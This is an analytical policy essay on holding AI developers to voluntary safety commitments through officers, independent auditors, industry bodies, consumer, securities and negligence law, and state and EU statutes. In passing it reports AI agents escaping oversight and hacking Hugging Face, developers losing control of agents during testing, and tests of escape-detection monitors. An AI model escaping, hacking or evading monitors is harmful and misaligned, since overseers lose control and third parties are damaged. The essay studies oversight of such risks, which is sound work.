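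They have to hold up in a dispute, however. Lehman could move Antoncic because her superiors controlled her job. An AI company could promise that only its independent directors may remove the officer, and that it will publish any removal, along with the officer's account of the reasons, within a week. The company could still break that promise, but the breach would be public.

A published name also makes it easier to ask questions. At almost no cost, each of the White House accord's six signatories could name its internal team's leader publicly when it forms the team, state whether that person can halt a release, and announce any successor. If another agent then broke into a company's servers, a senator would know whom to call as a witness, and the officer would have been aware in advance that they might have to testify.

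## Do outside auditors and peer review make a voluntary framework work?

An accountable officer is an employee, and the people she may have to overrule can affect her career. An outside auditor is more independent, but the company usually pays the auditor and decides whether to renew the contract, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

In most auditing, including financial audits and ISO 14001 certification, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran a rare test of what happens when someone else does both.

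### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme that researchers studied, each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence over a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so an auditor who took every reading for the average fee would have lost money.

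The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. The auditor's fee, a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, came from a central pool instead of the plant.
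3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the readings matched the repeat checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The colleges also made surprise repeat checks at some plants under the old system, which showed that its audits were unreliable. The legal limit for suspended particles in a plant's air emissions was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

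The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining. But some auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal maximum, and roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year.

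About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in average pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

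The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. Duflo and colleagues expected a plant to clean up only if a truthful report would cost it more than the clean-up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that independent audits help a regulator who is willing to act on them, but it can't show what honest audits would achieve if nobody could punish a bad result.

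The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't separate their effects. The higher fee alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have accepted it and kept inventing measurements. The researchers estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. The repeat checks made inventing them risky. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

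### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The US nuclear industry relies on inspectors who know the work because they do it themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they also fund.

INPO evaluates each plant every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the site operates and reviewing its data. The team reports strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers must reply in writing with what they will do about the weaknesses. INPO also grades each plant. The industry's chief executives see the grades, but the public doesn't. A poor grade is embarrassing at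 the executives' yearly conference. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, who chaired the power company American Electric Power, called chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, so each owner has a financial reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. Devanney, a commentator who thinks much less of the federal regulator's inspectors than of INPO's, writes that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

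The industry's record improved a great deal. A year after the accident, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, though, and it is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. Owners earn more when their reactors run, so they had reason to improve anyway. Every US plant belongs to INPO, so there are no US plants outside it for comparison. The government was also rewriting its own rules, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the regulator's reforms between 1979 and 1985 with helping to make the industry safer.

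Peer pressure from INPO helped at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but it seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the chief executive left in 1988. This is a reason to doubt Claims Journal's account, which attributed INPO's success to chief executives and frank, private reviews, and denied that federal authority or penalties made it work.

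AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. In 1979 most power companies were local monopolies, so an engineer from another company could see everything at little commercial risk. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Reactors also change slowly, and experienced operators broadly agree on what a well-run plant looks like, whereas people who test AI models are still working out their methods. Also, no law makes one AI developer pay for another's accident.

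### Who audits the AI developers?

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor and has until 31 December 2026 to hire it. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditor's purpose as "to monitor model safety". That purpose is broader than checking whether controls work as intended, but it sets no standard of safety.

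In September, Anthropic's Amodei had already made a more ambitious pledge to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Altman promised to match him. Anthropic's arrangements are better documented. The main sources are CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

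| Evaluator at Anthropic | Work or access | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Six staff with office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR takes no payment | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Not announced | Needs Anthropic's approval |
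| Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage | Anthropic | More limited than METR's |

Faculty's position is closest to that of the auditors under Gujarat's old system. Anthropic chose it and pays for its work, and Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had earned a clean report or a business partner had softened it.

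METR has less of a conflict of interest. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for such work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. But an organisation that exists to study frontier models needs that access as much as an ordinary auditor needs a fee, and Anthropic could decline to renew it after a harsh report, whereas the plant in Gujarat could not dismiss its auditor.

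Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and recommended treating the arrangement as a pilot.

OpenAI has announced less. In October it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. The company had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage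 other employees from talking to evaluators, who learn a good deal from staff.

OpenAI does let some outsiders look for faults. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI could presumably fix and might not have found alone.

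### What may the auditors see and publish?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But another Reuters report, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

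METR's terms at Anthropic, announced ten days later, clearly improve on what those people described. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic therefore has a reason to redact sparingly, since a public objection from a respected evaluator would be embarrassing.

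METR's staff still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but each hides something relevant to risk. Without customer data, for example, METR has to rely more on Anthropic's account of how people misuse its models. Publication raises the same difficulty, because a technical detail that a competitor would want may also be what makes a model dangerous.

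Less is public about the other four signatories' plans. Even at Anthropic, METR could publish a finding that a release was reckless, but it couldn't delay the release or fine anyone.

### An industry body that might not be able to expel anyone

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint organisation that might fill part of this gap. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It would test advanced models before release, with industry funding and government oversight, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

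The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

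According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or who could join. They expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round of assessments.

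Accreditation could keep out the most careless auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient of those that qualified. To copy Gujarat's reform, the body would have to collect money from all its members, assign each one an auditor at random, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because the evaluators best known for this work, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly non-profit. Developers have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave fewer evaluators to choose from and make each more dependent on a single developer.

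Expulsion is the weakest point of the plan. The law requires most US stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. A nuclear plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance. An AI developer expelled from the new body could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments required membership. The White House accord has no procedure for expelling a signatory.

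Giving the body power to exclude companies could also harm competition. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but smaller rivals have reason to worry if three companies write the rules and can shut others out of the market. FINRA has similar powers over its members, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises how it uses them.

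### What can an auditor test if there is no threshold?

Gujarat's auditors compared each reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams. Without that limit, they could still have reported a reading of 300, but nobody could have called it a violation. An auditor working under the accord is in much the same position, able to report findings but with no threshold to judge them against.

Suppose a developer has a system that detects AI agents trying to escape from a test environment. An auditor stages 100 escape attempts, and the system catches 70. The auditor can confirm that the system exists and that staff respond to its alarms. If the developer claimed a detection rate of 90%, the auditor can also show that the claim was wrong. But if the developer claimed only 70%, the system works as claimed, and the accord gives the auditor no basis for saying that 30 missed escapes are too many. If the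 developer had promised not to train agents with internet access until the system caught 95 of 100 attempts, the same result would show that this training could not go ahead.

An audit under a framework without thresholds can establish that a procedure exists and how well it works, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable by any standard the company has agreed to. Such an audit is still useful. Auditors in Gujarat often seem not to have taken the readings at all, but a company whose safety procedures exist mainly on paper would have trouble passing even a modest, honest audit.

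A skilled evaluator can also judge the risk itself. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. With that much evidence, METR can say whether it finds the company's argument convincing. INPO's teams exercise similar judgement when they inspect a nuclear plant, but nuclear plants also have to meet federal safety limits, and a regulator can close them. A developer that disagrees with METR can publish a reply and release the model without breaking any promise in the accord.

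An auditor could partly make up for the missing threshold by publishing its own before the work starts. For instance, it could commit to calling a monitoring system inadequate if the system misses more than five escape attempts in 100. The company wouldn't have to meet that threshold, but it would be harder for either side to decide afterwards that a much higher miss rate was acceptable. However, a company free to choose its auditor might pick one that published no threshold.

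## How can a voluntary promise acquire legal force?

The White House accord sets no penalty if an auditor proves that a developer skipped its promised tests, but some laws might. Regulators can act against companies that mislead customers, shareholders can sue over false statements, and people harmed by a careless developer can claim damages. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The European Union imposes duties on developers whether or not they have promised anything.

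The wording of a promise matters more under some of these laws than under others. Suppose a developer's safety framework contains one of these two sentences:

- Vague: "We believe that powerful models should undergo appropriate testing before release."
- Precise: "Before we release any frontier model, an outside firm will run our published hacking tests on it, and we will publish the results on the day of release."

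The developer then releases a model without outside tests and leaves the sentence on its website. The model, working as an agent, deletes a hospital's patient records.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of customers | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | Order to stop; fines under many state laws |
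| Statements to investors | Shareholders, Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Damages, fines |
| Negligence | People or organisations that suffered harm | Carelessness that caused the harm | Damages |
| State laws on frontier AI | State attorneys general | Failure to publish or follow a framework, or a false statement about it | Fines |
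| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of a duty in the Act | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the Commission's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and could affect what they buy or do. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

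False claims about the present are the easiest to prove. In 2020 Zoom settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people on a call unlock its contents, while holding keys that could have given it access to their meetings. A promise about the future is harder to prove deceptive, because a company can sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind. The Commission has a much stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after it had stopped complying.

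If the hypothetical developer left the precise sentence online, a hospital could reasonably conclude that an outside firm had tested the model. The Commission could show that this was false by asking the developer to name the firm. The vague sentence expresses only a belief, so the Commission would have to show that the developer didn't hold it, or that customers would read the sentence as a claim about this model. The Commission might succeed, because the law considers the overall impression a statement gives, but the developer could answer that its own staff had done "appropriate" testing.

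The developer could also argue that few customers read safety frameworks. That defence is plausible when the promise is about biological weapons and customers use the chatbot to write emails, but weaker when the promise is about hacking tests on an agent that a hospital gives access to its systems.

The Commission can rarely fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking privacy promises to its users, and Facebook accepted an order without paying anything. In 2019, after the Commission accused it of violating that order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. It also had to set up an independent privacy committee of its board, submit to outside assessments, and have Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties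 for false certificates. On privacy, Meta is already bound by a stricter version of much of what it promised in the accord.

### The federal investigation and California's lawsuit

The Commission is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair and deceptive practices. It began investigating before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to an unnamed source cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the Commission had not said whether it had found any violations.

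The latest public step appears to be the civil subpoenas the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, they seek documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing material. Investigators could then compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff knew.

It is hard to predict whether a case will follow. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, but he also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Trump has opposed new rules but has also written that law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to".

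On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and also accused it of creating a public nuisance, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

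OpenAI's own assurances are central to the case. In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it in fact ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

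If the state can prove those facts, an assertion of constant oversight will be much easier to discredit than an assertion of "robust" monitoring, which OpenAI could defend by describing whatever monitoring it had. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so vague wording can't defeat the whole case.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Neither shows whether its earlier assurances were true, but a judge could consider both when deciding what OpenAI still has to change.

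### Promises to investors

Three of the accord's signatories are already publicly traded: Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was expected to file for a public offering within weeks.

US securities law bans false or misleading statements about anything that would matter to a reasonable investor. In most cases, shareholders must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about the truth. But they can sue over a serious error in the registration statement, the document with which a company first offers shares to the public, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign this document, and signers are personally liable for such errors unless they can show that they checked it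 with reasonable care. If a company repeated a safety promise there, named people would be responsible for it, even if the company's safety framework named no one.

Courts often dismiss claims about vague statements. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code, which he had publicly championed. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it.

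The mining company Vale made more specific claims about its dams, one of which collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in January 2019, killing 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Vale told investors all its dams were certified stable while knowing it had obtained this dam's certificate improperly. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case in 2023. A false safety claim can therefore lead to legal action on behalf of investors, even when the victims are mostly workers and neighbours.

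A shareholder claim based on the vague sentence about testing would probably fail, as the claim over Hewlett-Packard's code did. If a registration statement repeated the precise sentence, and the shares fell after the hospital's losses exposed the missing tests, shareholders would have a good claim. But they could recover only their own losses, and the hospital would get nothing. Shareholders also have little reason to complain about skipped tests while the shares are rising.

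### Negligence

The hospital itself could sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the damage. It wouldn't have to show that the developer had made a promise, but a promise could help a jury decide what a careful developer would have done.

Usual industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owner responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A developer that skips outside tests is therefore in a weaker position if its rivals run them, but a court can still find it negligent if none do.

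Courts have disagreed about whether a jury may consider a company's own rules. In 1898 Minnesota's highest court refused to let a jury consider a streetcar company's rules for its drivers, reasoning that a company would otherwise be worse off for writing careful rules than for having none. Many courts now let juries consider such rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard. California's Supreme Court did so in 1968, in a case about a crash involving a police car.

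A promise can also create a duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who undertakes to protect other people and does it carelessly may be liable if this increases the danger or if those people relied on the protection. The plaintiff in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI*, a private lawsuit from June 2026, claims negligent undertaking as well as defective design and inadequate warnings, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). It is not yet clear how far courts will extend the doctrine to published safety frameworks.

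With the precise promise, the hospital could tell the jury that the developer itself had considered outside tests necessary. If the promise were vague, the hospital would need expert witnesses to explain which tests a careful developer runs, and they could cite other companies' frameworks. Vague wording therefore weakens this claim less than it would a deception claim. Causation would be harder to prove. The developer could argue that outside testers would probably have missed the fault too, and if the jury agreed, even the precise promise would not help the hospital.

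Negligence law also works only after the harm, and compensation for a very large disaster could exceed everything the developer owns.

### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm or relied on the framework.

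The hypothetical developer would breach SB 53 by ignoring the precise sentence in its framework, but it could hardly breach the vague one. SB 53 doesn't require a company to keep promises it makes elsewhere, such as those in a joint pledge. The six signatories of the White House accord could bring their promises under the law by copying them into their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced an earlier version of the text, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessments and internal governance. The earlier version also required developers to designate a senior employee responsible for compliance, as CIO Dive reported, but the new list of ten subjects doesn't include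 such a person. New York also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as generally similar to the other two laws, but with a required independent audit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The accord has none of these requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting dates, and the technology distributor Carahsoft summarises the filing duties and fines.

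| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Thresholds | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own in detail | Law generally tracks the other two |
| Responsible people | Developer describes its internal governance | Developer describes its internal governance | Developer describes how it ensures implementation and files designated contacts |
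| Audit | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In Illinois and New York, only the state can enforce these duties. California's law doesn't expressly bar private lawsuits, though only the attorney general can seek its fines, according to Wilson Sonsini. The laws also face federal opposition, as Trump has ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

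A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue, because the framework duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A prosecutor might count several violations, and losing a public case would hurt a developer's reputation, but the fine alone would not persuade the developer to delay an important release.

### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" cyber capability under its framework. The group alleged that the framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

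OpenAI replied that its framework requires these safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company considered the wording "ambiguous" and had set out its interpretation in a safety report it released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for that kind of independence, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement.

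Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That criticism is fair because a company that explains an unclear rule on the day it applies can choose the explanation that suits its product. A court might still find OpenAI's interpretation reasonable. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and OpenAI does not appear to have been fined under SB 53.

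The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it. New York's law, which closely resembles California's, shows how that can happen. It counts a developer's loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also counts a model's deception of its developer, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When California sued over the break-in, the cover of its complaint cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

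### Europe's voluntary code and its binding law

The EU AI Act applies to developers that sell general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million.

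The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Other developers must demonstrate compliance another way.

The code is more specific than the state laws. Signatories promise to define measurable levels of risk, assign responsibility within the company for managing those risks, and in most cases use independent outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents by a deadline, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company chooses its own risk levels but has to justify them to a regulator that can reject them.

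Under the Act, the wording of the hypothetical developer's promise hardly matters. If the developer ran no tests on one of the most powerful models, it would violate the Act whichever promise it had made. If its own staff ran thorough tests, it might comply with the Act despite breaking the precise promise. A developer that had signed the code would also have to explain why it hadn't used outside evaluators. The Act is the only one of the five routes that lets a regulator penalise poor testing before any harm occurs and without the developer having promised to test.

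### Do companies respond by promising less?

A company that can be sued over a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one, or none. The risk of being sued could therefore remove the commitments that outsiders find most useful. Minnesota judges had a similar worry in 1898.

Some companies have responded to legal risk by withdrawing their public claims. In June 2024, Canada passed a law that requires businesses to substantiate their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that had been promoting its climate plans, immediately removed nearly all the content from its website, citing legal uncertainty. But readers lose little when a company withdraws a claim it can't support, and it is unclear how many of the deleted claims were true.

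Meta had already signed the Seoul commitments when it refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, partly because of what it called legal uncertainties. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord, which carries no penalty. These choices are consistent with companies preferring promises with less legal weight, though Meta may just have disliked the contents of the code.

Companies can also keep binding and voluntary promises in separate documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for that law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. If Anthropic put its most ambitious promises only in the voluntary document, SB 53 might not require the company to keep them, although misleading statements about them could still count as deception. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause is weaker evidence for the objection, because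 the company retreated mainly over competition.

However, companies' frameworks grew fuller as the legal deadlines approached. Legal duties may therefore lead companies to write more but commit to less, and nobody seems to have measured the combined effect.

The usual answer to this objection is to require developers to disclose a minimum. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three state laws follow this approach. New York, for example, requires a developer's framework to describe thresholds. The laws also excuse a mistaken statement about compliance if it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith.

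So far, though, the minimum mostly concerns which subjects a framework must cover. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, or loosen one later as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

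California could still raise the minimum. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors, identifies choices the state has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks should be. The state could require every threshold to specify a capability, a test and the safeguard that must follow, but let the company set the level. A developer could still set the level too high, but outsiders could see it and compare it with rivals' levels. A framework that offered only the sentence about "appropriate testing" would then violate the law on the day the developer published it, before the release of any model.
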